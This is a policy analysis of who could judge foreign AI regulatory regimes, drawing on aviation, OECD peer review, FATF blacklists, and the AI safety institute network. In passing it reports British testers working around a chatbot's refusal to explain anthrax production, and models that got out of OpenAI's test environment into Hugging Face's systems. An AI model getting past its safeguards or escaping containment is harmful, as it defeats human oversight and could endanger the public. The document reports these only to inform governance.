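Aviation, one of the IAIO's main models, has had a central auditor for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still assesses foreign regulators itself, using the same standards. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* defines Category 1 countries as those that oversee their airlines in accordance with ICAO standards and Category 2 countries as those that do not.

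Part of the explanation is that the FAA had already built its own system when ICAO began compulsory audits of all its members in 1999. An FAA order traces the American programme to a foreign airline's crash in New York in 1990. The FAA also had to answer to the American public, and its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) describes the published rating as a notification to American travellers.

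ICAO also cannot decide who may fly where. In 2019, after a new assessment, the FAA lowered Costa Rica from Category 1, which it had held since 1996, to Category 2. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. An ICAO audit could have found the same faults, but only the American government could impose that restriction. An AI club could similarly let existing models stay on the market while keeping out new ones.

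The two systems can reach different results. ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA lowered the country to Category 2 that December. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Category 1 until April 2025, seven and a half years later. The two systems apply somewhat different tests. ICAO reserves these concerns for serious faults, while Category 1 requires a country to meet the standards for overseeing airlines more generally. This makes it hard for an importing state to rely on the central result alone. The 193 governments may be willing to publish only whether a country has serious faults, and an importer may want to know more.

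Governments also want to act quickly when their own citizens are in danger. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, Britain stopped all its flights to and from that airport without having to wait for an international audit. Trager and colleagues expect AI to work the same way. They suggest that leading states could run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's, particularly where those states have AI safety knowledge they won't share. They recognise that separate tests of foreign companies might make an IAIO certificate less valuable.

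ICAO does some things that the FAA can't. After auditing Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it helped bring in experts from four countries to train people on site, which is more useful to a struggling regulator than a bad rating. It also audits the United States. According to The Air Current, which reviewed an internal FAA meeting, one such audit found no significant safety concerns while the agency faced heavy criticism for its oversight of Boeing. That may mean the critics exaggerated, or that the audit was too coarse to detect what worried them. Either way, a central auditor can examine its most powerful member by the same procedure it uses for everyone else, which a unilateral system has nobody to do.

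### Time, absent powers and deadlock

A new international organisation could take so long to set up that the models it was meant to govern would be obsolete. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades. Trager and colleagues argue that governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. They cite ICAO, whose founding treaty 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. But ICAO took another 55 years to start auditing all its members, and an AI club would need audits from the beginning.

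A small club could move faster. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with just a few major players, and Harack lists not needing a treaty as an advantage. A few governments could fund a secretariat and write its findings into their own import rules. According to the full paper, a club would also share sensitive information more readily but would have less legitimacy with the countries left out.

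The absence of the leading AI states would do more damage than delay. If neither the United States nor China sought a certificate, the members would have to ban many of the best models, including ones their own companies already depend on. Allied businesses briefly experienced something similar in June 2026, when they suddenly lost two American models. Washington has also shown little enthusiasm for international oversight. It took part in the UN's 2026 talks only at working level, where its representative stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

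The IAIO's defenders answer that exclusion would become too expensive if most large markets adopted the ban. This is plausible for a country with a few promising developers and a small domestic market, but much less so for the United States, which could retaliate and whose products the members would miss. Reserved seats might make membership more attractive. The IAEA's board keeps places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, with the seats changing hands as other countries catch up. But the states with the most companies to protect would then always have a say in judging everyone else's rules.

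Powerful members would also make deadlock more likely. According to the paper, the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and an organisation with too much infighting would achieve little. Weighted votes could keep large states as members without giving each a veto. Consensus tends to give powerful states more influence in practice, although it sounds fairer.

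The club could also decide in advance what happens when the members can't agree. It could let the staff's recommendation stand unless a majority rejects it, much as the EU does with its data findings, so that disagreement among members doesn't stop the work. For AI safety, a club might prefer to apply that rule only to recommended refusals and require a vote in favor before admitting anyone. Country B would then be kept out whenever the members couldn't agree, even if its regulator had been doing a good job all along.

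## How would peer review on the OECD model decide?

In *Peer Review*, the OECD's account of the method, Pagani (2002) defines peer review as a "systematic examination and assessment" of a state's performance by other states. The ultimate goal is to help the reviewed state improve its policies and meet agreed standards. According to an archived OECD page, the reviewing states are later reviewed themselves.

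An AI club would want more than advice on how to improve, because it would have to decide whether to give market access to Country B, the invented applicant whose regulator has never blocked a release. But peer reviewers have spent more than twenty years examining whether governments apply the laws they have passed, the question on which NOAA Fisheries' paperwork was weakest. Some of their reviews also lead to serious penalties.

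### One review from start to finish

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery monitors a 1997 convention that obliges states to punish their own companies for bribing foreign officials. Governments are tempted to enforce it weakly, because a country that prosecutes its exporters may lose contracts to rivals from countries that don't. AI safety rules create a similar temptation. According to the OECD, review is compulsory for every party to the convention. Phase 1 covers the text of the law, Phase 2 covers its application, and later phases concentrate on whether the authorities investigate and punish companies.

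If a club reviewed Country B's AI regime in the same way, it would begin by announcing the review and asking outsiders for evidence, as the OECD does with a public call for written submissions. According to UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026), civil society groups can learn from published schedules how and when they can contribute. An engineer who had seen the regulator ignore a warning would likewise know from the announcement where to send the evidence.

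Country B would then fill in a questionnaire about its own regime. Civil society groups and other countries can also provide information. In the review run by the Organization of American States, civil society groups complete the same questionnaire as the government (Carraro and Jongen, 2020, *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*). The OECD's *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide* (2019) includes a model letter asking the other members to comment on the country under review. In an AI review, another member might report that it asked Country B's regulator about a dangerous model and never got a reply.

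Next, examiners from two other countries visit for about a week, supported by OECD staff. They meet officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. In Country B, they could ask the regulator whether it had ever sought to change or delay a model, then ask the developers separately. They might find that the regulator describes three delays but no developer remembers any, which they could not have learned from reading the statute.

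The examiners and staff draft a report, and the reviewed country comments on it. The whole working group then discusses the draft privately in Paris, adopts a final version with recommendations, and publishes it. The country must later report what it has done about the recommendations. If it performs poorly enough, it must repeat the evaluation.

### Who can block the report

The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page says the group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one". Every member has to agree except the country under review, which can argue about the wording but can't veto it. Reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption, which has 187 parties, give the reviewed state a say over the final text. The UN automatically publishes only an executive summary of each report. Carraro and Jongen report that by 2020 more than half of the reviewed states had allowed it to publish the rest.

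Consensus minus one still leaves every other member with a veto. If nine club members want to call Country B's regulator timid and the tenth is a close ally of Country B, the tenth can hold out for softer wording. At the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, the assessors' conclusions stand unless the members overrule them by consensus minus one. A single member that agrees with the assessors can therefore stop the others from overruling their criticism, so a club worried about leniency towards allies would do better to copy the FATF.

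The bribery group requires full consensus for its other decisions, including whether to admit a new country. A club that copied both rules could publish a favorable report on Country B and still keep it out because one member objected.

### What happens after a bad review

The FATF, the bribery group and the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes respond differently when a country performs badly. The Global Forum reviews whether tax authorities share information with one another.

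| | Working Group on Bribery | Global Forum | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in 2020 | 44 states | 160 jurisdictions | More than 200, including those reviewed by nine regional bodies |
| What it publishes | A report with recommendations | A report and a rating | A report, and separate ratings for law and effectiveness |
| Main pressure on a poor performer | Repeat reviews and bad publicity | A poor rating that other governments can act on | A public list that banks can act on |

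The bribery group can send a letter or a delegation to a country's ministers, or issue a critical press statement. Delegates dread having to repeat an evaluation, because it takes up the time of officials in several ministries. The group can also warn that a country's companies deserve extra scrutiny. Britain passed its Bribery Act after the group threatened to blacklist British companies, although a bribery scandal had already increased the pressure for a new law.

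The Global Forum grades jurisdictions from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The EU uses these grades when it draws up its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, and member states can penalize the jurisdictions listed. In an AI club, peer reviewers could likewise issue the grades, while each importing state's law would set the access that each grade brings.

The FATF has two public lists. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and the listing doesn't itself restrict any transactions. For countries on the black list, the FATF asks all governments in *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* to require extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. When the political scientist Julia Morse discussed the lists in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, only Iran and North Korea had ever faced countermeasures.

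Morse argues that banks do most of the enforcing. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and the FATF's list gives banks a simple way to decide which customers are risky. Payments to and from listed countries become slower and more expensive, and local banks then lobby their own government to get the country off the list.

An AI club couldn't count on this. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model from Country B doesn't face a fine for failing to check Country B's regulator. Unless the members gave buyers a similar duty or restricted access themselves, companies might keep buying despite the list.

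### Separate scores for law and practice

The FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. The technical compliance ratings show whether its laws and institutions meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations. The effectiveness ratings cover eleven outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks control their risks and whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. Each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for listing, but gets some time to improve first.

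Country B would score well for technical compliance because its statute contains everything the club asks for. Its effectiveness score would depend on how the regulator had handled actual problems. Suppose developers had reported two serious problems, and the regulator's staff had understood both reports and made the companies fix the models before release. The regulator would deserve a good score even though it had never blocked a model. It would deserve a low score if nobody had acted on the reports because nobody on the staff could understand them.

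Keeping the scores separate prevents a well-drafted statute from making up for an idle regulator. A club could require a minimum score on each, or give provisional access to a country with good law but unproven practice. The club would also know what to ask for. Country B, for example, might need to hire engineers but not change its statute.

The effectiveness score takes more judgment. Morse says even financial regulators don't fully agree on what effective laws look like. If a country had never blocked a release, two teams of examiners could give it different scores, depending on how dangerous they thought the models had been.

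### Whether listing changes the law

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied how quickly countries made terrorist financing a crime. Between February 2010 and June 2016, the FATF listed 57 countries and removed 46 of them. Morse used a Cox model to compare how soon countries criminalized terrorist financing, while allowing for other differences between them, including their earlier laws on terrorist financing, their capacity to govern and how many other countries had already acted.

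Morse's appendix describes a version of the model with 137 countries. In that version, a listed country that had not yet passed such a law was about nine times as likely to pass one at any given moment as a similar unlisted country. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets. In the talk, Morse put the chance of having a strong law after five years at almost 100% for listed countries and about 25% for unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, were slower than many listed countries.

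The model also estimates the effect of having ratings bad enough to qualify for the list. There is no clear effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. This suggests that bad ratings alone had much less effect than being listed. If a club only published reports on foreign AI regimes, governments might therefore take a long time to act on them.

The FATF chose which countries to list, so listed countries may have differed from the others in ways the model missed. But those differences would have to be large to explain a ninefold gap. The timing is also consistent with listing having an effect, since about 20 countries had strong laws on terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 had them six years later.

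It is less certain that banks caused the change. Morse found that foreign banks' lending to listed countries fell by between 14% and about 25%, depending on the model. But some of that analysis left out many countries because of missing data. Adding them back shrinks the estimated 14% fall to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) do find a financial effect. They compared flows just before and after the FATF published its decisions, and separately modelled the surrounding months with a large set of economic controls. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The falls were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

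These results could both fit Morse's finding about laws, because a finance minister who expects to lose foreign money may act before losing any. A club might also get quick results by threatening exclusion, at least until some country defied the threat and the club didn't exclude it.

Banks are also slow to resume business after a country leaves the grey list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned, probably because banks had closed relationships that were expensive to rebuild. If AI buyers behaved similarly, Country B could fix its regulator and still lose customers. Access rules written into members' own laws would be easier to reverse than buyers' decisions.

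### What the participants think

Carraro and Jongen took part in a research project, led by Thomas Conzelmann of Maastricht University, that surveyed and interviewed people involved in peer reviews and observed some of their meetings. An online survey covering the bribery group went to 192 delegates and OECD staff in 2015, and 74 replied.

About 76% of those who answered the question thought the group created strong peer pressure on states, but only 51% thought it created strong public pressure. About 72% thought its reports gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a country's performance. Nine in ten delegates felt pressure to act on the recommendations their country had received.

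The respondents were judging a process they ran themselves, and most of the people invited didn't reply. Their answers are better evidence of how the meetings feel than of what governments do afterwards. In interviews, delegates said that the pressure often failed to reach ministries whose officials had not attended. One delegate told the government about a negative report, and it drew little reaction.

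Country B's AI regulator might have the same experience. A harsh review could convince its head that the agency needs twenty more engineers, but the finance minister might never have heard of the club. The prospect of losing market access would strengthen the regulator's case for hiring them.

Delegates also said that scandals made governments more receptive. When a scandal broke, the group had often already reported what was wrong with the law, so reformers had a list of changes ready. That helps, but a club would hope to get the changes made before an AI model caused a scandal.

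### Whether better ratings mean less crime

Almost every country now has the laws the FATF asks for. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with its requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet a data leak showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed routine violations by banks and law firms around the world. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law required, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

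These cases show that laundering continues despite the laws, but not whether there would have been more without them. Morse says there isn't good data on how much money criminals launder, so the FATF has turned to things it can count, such as the criminal assets that governments seize. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and countries that adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer of them. Morse warns that this is only a correlation, since a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures too.

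The record on bribery is similar. All 44 members of the bribery group had passed laws against bribing foreign officials, but an OECD count found that 21 of them had never concluded a case. Country B would resemble those 21 members. The review exposed the gap between law and practice, which an adjudicator needs to know about, but it often created too little pressure to close that gap.

There is fairly good evidence that reviews backed by penalties lead countries to pass laws, but only weak evidence that they reduce the underlying harm. AI catastrophes are rarer than bribes, so a club would find it even harder to measure the harm its reviews prevented. It would have to rely on intermediate signs, such as how often a serious evaluation result led to a change in the model.

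### From companies' reports to a review of states

The OECD already runs a reporting framework for advanced AI, but the reports come from the companies and other organisations that develop the technology. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for these developers, known as the Hiroshima code, and the OECD launched the reporting framework for it in February 2025. Developers that choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they assess and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Under this framework, the OECD does not send examiners to question national regulators, and it does not grade countries.

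The companies' answers could still help a team reviewing Country B. If a developer there reported that an outside laboratory had tested its model, the team could ask the regulator what the laboratory found and whether anyone had read the results.

Such a team would be hard to assemble. In the earlier example of a ten-member club judging twenty outside regimes, if two countries led each review, each member would help lead four reviews, compared with twenty assessments each if the members worked separately. But members without a body that evaluates AI could send little more than a lawyer to read the statute, so a few states would repeatedly have to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous. The FATF, which can draw on officials from all over the world, expects its current round of reviews to take nearly six years.

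Secrecy would be a bigger problem in AI reviews than in bribery reviews. Country B's inspection files might describe how its best company trains its models, and one of the examiners might come from a country with a competing company. This is why Trager and colleagues wanted the home regulator to act as a firewall. A club could let only secretariat staff see the most sensitive files and have them answer the examiners' questions, but the examiners would then rely on the staff's reading of the most important evidence.

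Peer reviewers also need an agreed standard to assess a country against. The FATF has its 40 recommendations, and its assessors follow a handbook of nearly 200 pages. The EU and South Korea don't even use the same computing threshold for their strictest rules, so a club would have a lot to negotiate before it could send Country B a questionnaire.

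## Could the network of AI safety institutes decide?

Peer review teams for AI regimes would need people who can tell a rigorous model evaluation from a superficial one. Governments have been hiring such people into AI safety institutes, and the institutes of nine countries and the EU already work together in a network. The institutes are good at testing what a model can do, but judging Country B, the hypothetical applicant whose regulator has never blocked a release, would also require them to examine what that regulator does.

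### What the network has done so far

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU set up the network in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In a December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government described the renaming as a change of focus too, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name is probably more accurate, since the members mostly compare ways of testing models and don't assess one another's laws.

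They have also run tests together. In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise covering ten languages, human reviewers and AI graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable.

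In 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the exercise and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. It doesn't list the United States. The testers looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They wanted to improve their methods rather than rank the models, because a tester who checks only an agent's final answer can miss a dangerous step on the way to it.

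Testers can disagree even if they all use the same method. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute and published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. Two institutes that each picked their own 100 questions could therefore report 83 and 87 for the same model. If a club set its limit for a dangerous ability at 85, they would disagree about whether the model was over it, even though neither had made a mistake.

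The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It advises independent evaluators on how to choose existing tests, run them and track down errors. For example, evaluators should grade every model's answers by the same criteria but may need to vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. They should also watch for models that were trained on the test questions.

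The advice covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and mostly those that measure what a model can do. It leaves out:

- tests of agents
- attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- the interpretation of results

A club would care about most of these. The models that got from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so by taking actions, which a multiple-choice test can't reproduce. The lack of guidance on interpretation matters even more for an adjudicator, who has to decide how bad a result must be before a regulator should have acted on it. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

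### Testing a model and judging a regime

Suppose the network's best testers spent a month on Country B's most capable model and found nothing alarming. The regulator may have made the developer fix problems earlier, the developer may have been careful without prompting, or the model may be too weak to do much harm. The test results would be the same in all three cases, but only the first would count in favour of the regime.

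A bad test result is stronger evidence about a regime than a good one, because a dangerous model on the market means that the regime has failed at least once. Finding out why requires investigating the regulator, which is work for lawyers, auditors and former inspectors, since an engineer who is excellent at breaking a model's safeguards may never have read an enforcement file.

The network could learn more by retesting several models, but it would need a large sample. Suppose Country B's regulator has cleared 20 models, three of which it should have stopped. If the network retests five chosen at random, it has about a 40% chance of picking none of the three, because 6,188 of the 15,504 possible samples of five contain only sound models. If it retests ten, the chance falls to about 11%.

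The network could also test Country B's evaluators by giving them a model that its members had already studied and checking whether the evaluators found the same dangers. This would help to settle whether the regulator has people who would recognise a dangerous model, but not whether it would dare to stop a national champion.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The committee was discussing British AI policy, but its argument applies at least as strongly to deciding which countries' AI the British public will be exposed to.

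### Who has the expertise

The four candidates have almost opposite strengths.

| | Testing frontier models | Judging foreign law and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Importing state | Good in a few states with well-staffed institutes, little or none elsewhere | Good on legal texts, weaker on practice abroad |
| Club body | None at first; it would have to hire testers or borrow them from members | None at first, but its staff would learn from each case |
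| Peer review | Depends on which states send examiners | Good, because examiners do similar work at home and can question officials |
| Institute network | The best of the four, though uneven among members | Little, apart from the EU's AI Office |

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders include people who held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. They bring scarce knowledge but may also be biased. Few trade ministries could do the testing described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and when it refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own.

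Published figures for the other large institutes are older. The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2023, the British government put £100 million into its institute's predecessor. These figures cover different things in different years, so they give only a rough idea of relative size, and none of them measures how many people could assess a foreign regulator.

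The AI Office comes closest to having both kinds of expertise, because it must evaluate models and enforce the AI Act against the companies that make them. Its officials know from experience what it takes to get an answer out of a reluctant developer. If the network judged regimes, the other members would have to hire people with similar experience or leave much of the work to the EU, in which case the network's finding on Country B would look a lot like the EU's.

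### Access to the models

The network's expertise is of little use without access to the models, and for some risks testers need that access before a model is released. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The reason a senior official gave to Politico began "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic had already announced its Mythos 5.1 model for American organisations only and did not give it to the British institute.

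The administration then changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times and based on a Telegraph report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

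A request from one member of the network stopped another from testing, even though the two are close allies. Seventeen days is a short time, and the White House had a reason for wanting to go first, but a developer's home government would have a much stronger motive to interfere if its companies could lose a market because of the test. Country B could ask its developers to stop cooperating as soon as a review began to go badly.

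A club could respond with a rule denying a favorable finding to any country that withholds its models. Country B would probably give in, but the United States might not.

Britain may get stronger powers of its own. The Commons committee lists the lack of a statutory right to model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. In October the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passes it, Britain would still have to enforce it against companies whose staff and computers are mostly abroad, perhaps over the objections of their home government. Its main threat would be to keep them out of the British market, which a larger club could threaten more convincingly.

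### A common format for test reports

A more modest job for the network would be to make test results from one country usable in another. The Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed in November 2026, describes a similar role. In the text published on Government.nl, the signatories recognise that the network can help countries in different parts of the world compare and use one another's evaluations. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results.

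The declaration gives the network no part in judging countries' laws. It refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which leaves each government to decide whether to accept a foreign standard. It also does little to secure access for evaluators. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which are voluntary.

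Christoph had suggested in February what a common format might contain. In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (2026), Christoph asks regulators and institutes to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, including:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested
- how much access they had to it
- how they tried to bring out its full abilities
- which statistical methods they used
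- which dangers they looked for
- what the known limitations are

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a report written for the EU and decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold. It would avoid a second test without having to promise in advance to accept the EU's results, as full mutual recognition would require. The countries wouldn't need to agree on how safe a model must be.

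Canada's institute proposes a similar list and adds the evaluator's conflicts of interest. It also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail, so that the developer and the members of the network could see the techniques that got past a model's safeguards but the public could not. This would ease the secrecy problem that peer reviewers face, at least for test results, although a government might hesitate to tell nine others about weaknesses in its best company's models.

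Agreeing on the format may be harder than expected. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the San Diego discussions, records no consensus on how flexible a template should be. Canada's institute warns that a rigid template could encourage evaluators to game it. However, a loose one lets a weak evaluator report only what it did well.

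For Country B, a standard report would expose some problems quickly. If the report showed that an outside laboratory had three days with the model and no access to its inner workings, an importer would know not to put much weight on a clean result. But it wouldn't show what the regulator did with the results. A club could improve on Christoph's list by requiring the regulator to attach a short note on who received the report, when, and what the developer had to change. A few dozen such notes would give an adjudicator much of the evidence that Country B's statute can't provide.

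### How governments accept each other's chemical tests

The OECD has run a system for sharing test results since 1981, when it adopted its decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. A chemical company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries must provide studies of the pesticide's effects, such as whether it poisons animals or pollutes water. If a laboratory in one participating country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept the data. Companies therefore don't have to repeat studies for each market, which spares a large number of animals and, by the OECD's estimate, saves about €309 million a year.

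Good laboratory practice is a set of rules for how a laboratory plans, carries out, records and archives a study. Governments adopted such rules after American inspectors in the 1970s found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had been fabricating results. Every participating country has a monitoring authority that inspects laboratories and audits individual studies. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask the authority in the country where it was done to audit it.

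The monitoring authorities also check one another. About once every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries visits each authority, reviews its procedures, watches its staff inspect a laboratory, and reports to an OECD working group. Countries outside the OECD can join. They start by accepting the other participants' data, but the others don't have to accept a newcomer's data until a team has evaluated its monitoring programme. India and South Africa are among those that have completed the process.

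Recognition covers only the data. Each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell, so one can ban a pesticide that another approves based on the same studies. Governments don't have to agree about farming, drinking water or how cautious to be, which probably helps explain why so many are willing to take part.

The visiting inspectors examine how a foreign authority works in practice, which the institute network has never done, but they examine only a small part of that work. If Country B joined a similar system for AI, inspectors could establish that its evaluators' reports were honest and complete. They would have no reason to ask whether the regulator acted on those reports.

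The institute network would also need stricter rules before it could run such a system. The OECD's test guidelines specify details such as how many animals to use and for how long, so that two laboratories do nearly the same study. The network's guidance leaves most such choices to the evaluator. This is sensible while the methods are still changing, but it makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator has followed the guidance.

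### How governments accept each other's security certificates

More than 30 countries have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers security certificates for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product against a list of security requirements. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country can benefit without building its own certification body. An AI club could offer small members the same choice.

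To issue certificates, a country must pass a test in which experts from existing members follow its certification body through the evaluation of real products and judge whether the body applies the criteria as they would. Members normally repeat the assessment every five years. The institute network could assess Country B's evaluators much the same way, if the developer agreed to let foreign experts watch.

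The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, each demanding more evidence and closer examination of the product. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since then they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows requirements that members have jointly developed for that type of product. Members doubted whether evaluators in different countries would reach the same result at the higher levels, which leave more to the evaluator's judgment.

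Smaller groups have gone further. A group of European governments that worked closely together recognised one another's certificates up to level 4, and at higher levels for a few products, including smart cards, where their evaluators had developed a shared way of working. An AI club might likewise start by recognising simple automated tests, then add tests of agents once its members' evaluators had done enough of them together.

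The arrangement also lets a member decline to recognise a certificate when the product will protect classified information. This exception makes little difference to a company buying an ordinary firewall. It would matter much more for frontier models, because the tests a club would most want to rely on concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, which governments treat as matters of national security. Governments would be reluctant to accept another country's word that a model is harmless in these areas, or to show another country how they had tested it.

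## Which adjudicators are most open to capture and political pressure?

An importing state is probably the easiest of the four adjudicators to pressure, because the government that judges a foreign regime also wants trade deals, arms sales and allies. The other three can be pressured too, because a club body depends on its members for money, peer reviewers work for governments with allies to protect, and AI safety institutes need the cooperation of developers and the support of their own governments. The best-documented cases come from finance, development and human rights.

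### Swiss stock exchanges

EU law generally requires investment firms that buy shares traded in the EU to use an EU trading venue or a foreign one that the European Commission recognises as equivalent. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) found that Switzerland met all four conditions for recognising its two exchanges: effective supervision, clear rules for admitting shares, regular information from the companies that issue them, and safeguards against insider dealing and manipulation. The Commission nevertheless recognised the exchanges for only one year and said renewal would depend in particular on progress towards a separate agreement on how Switzerland takes part in the EU's single market.

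According to Mondaq, the European Commission set no time limit when it recognised American, Hong Kong and Australian exchanges, and the limit it set for Swiss exchanges did not reflect any legal or supervisory deficiency. A year later, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) again found that Switzerland met all four conditions, and extended recognition by six months. In June 2019 the Commission judged progress on the wider agreement "insufficient", as Agence Europe reported, and let recognition lapse at the end of the month. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019) lists the points still in dispute as state subsidies, wage protection and free movement for EU citizens, none of which affects how well stock exchanges are supervised.

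A lot of business was at stake, since the main Swiss exchange handled about 70% of trading in the country's largest companies, according to FOW (2019). But Switzerland had a countermeasure ready. It barred EU venues from trading Swiss shares. The EU's restriction applied only to shares that were also traded in the EU, so European firms could go on buying Swiss shares in Zurich. Bruegel found little effect on prices or volumes in the first few weeks. Switzerland lifted the measure for the EU in May 2025, after the EU had changed its law, but was still seeking recognition, according to the Swiss finance ministry's international office (SIF, *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure*, 2025).

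Country B, the hypothetical applicant, would have no such way out. If a club shut out Country B's models, Country B would only complete the exclusion by forbidding its developers to sell there.

A finding that depends on wage rules is a poor guide to safety, though the EU could reply that it is entitled to set terms for access to its market and that it stated them openly. If an importing state refused to recognise Country B's regime during a quarrel over fishing rights, buyers couldn't tell from the refusal whether Country B's AI regulator was weak. Country B's government would also have less reason to spend money on improving the regulator.

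### The 2019 money-laundering list

An importer can also come under pressure to accept a regime that its own officials consider weak. On 13 February 2019 the Commission adopted a list of 23 jurisdictions whose weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing it considered a threat to the EU's financial system. European banks would have had to make extra checks on transactions involving those jurisdictions. For the first time, the Commission had applied its own criteria, which went beyond the FATF's. Its list included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, which the FATF had not listed.

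King Salman of Saudi Arabia wrote to all the EU's leaders, warning of difficulties for trade and investment. An EU official quoted by Reuters said Riyadh had threatened to cut contracts with member states (Guarascio 2019). The Saudi finance ministry summoned the EU's ambassadors, and a diplomat said Washington was pressing governments too. Blocking the list of high-risk countries required 21 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Twenty-seven of the 28 objected at the first stage, according to Agence Europe's *Member States will officially reject list of non-EU countries at high risk*, and member states rejected it unanimously on 7 March.

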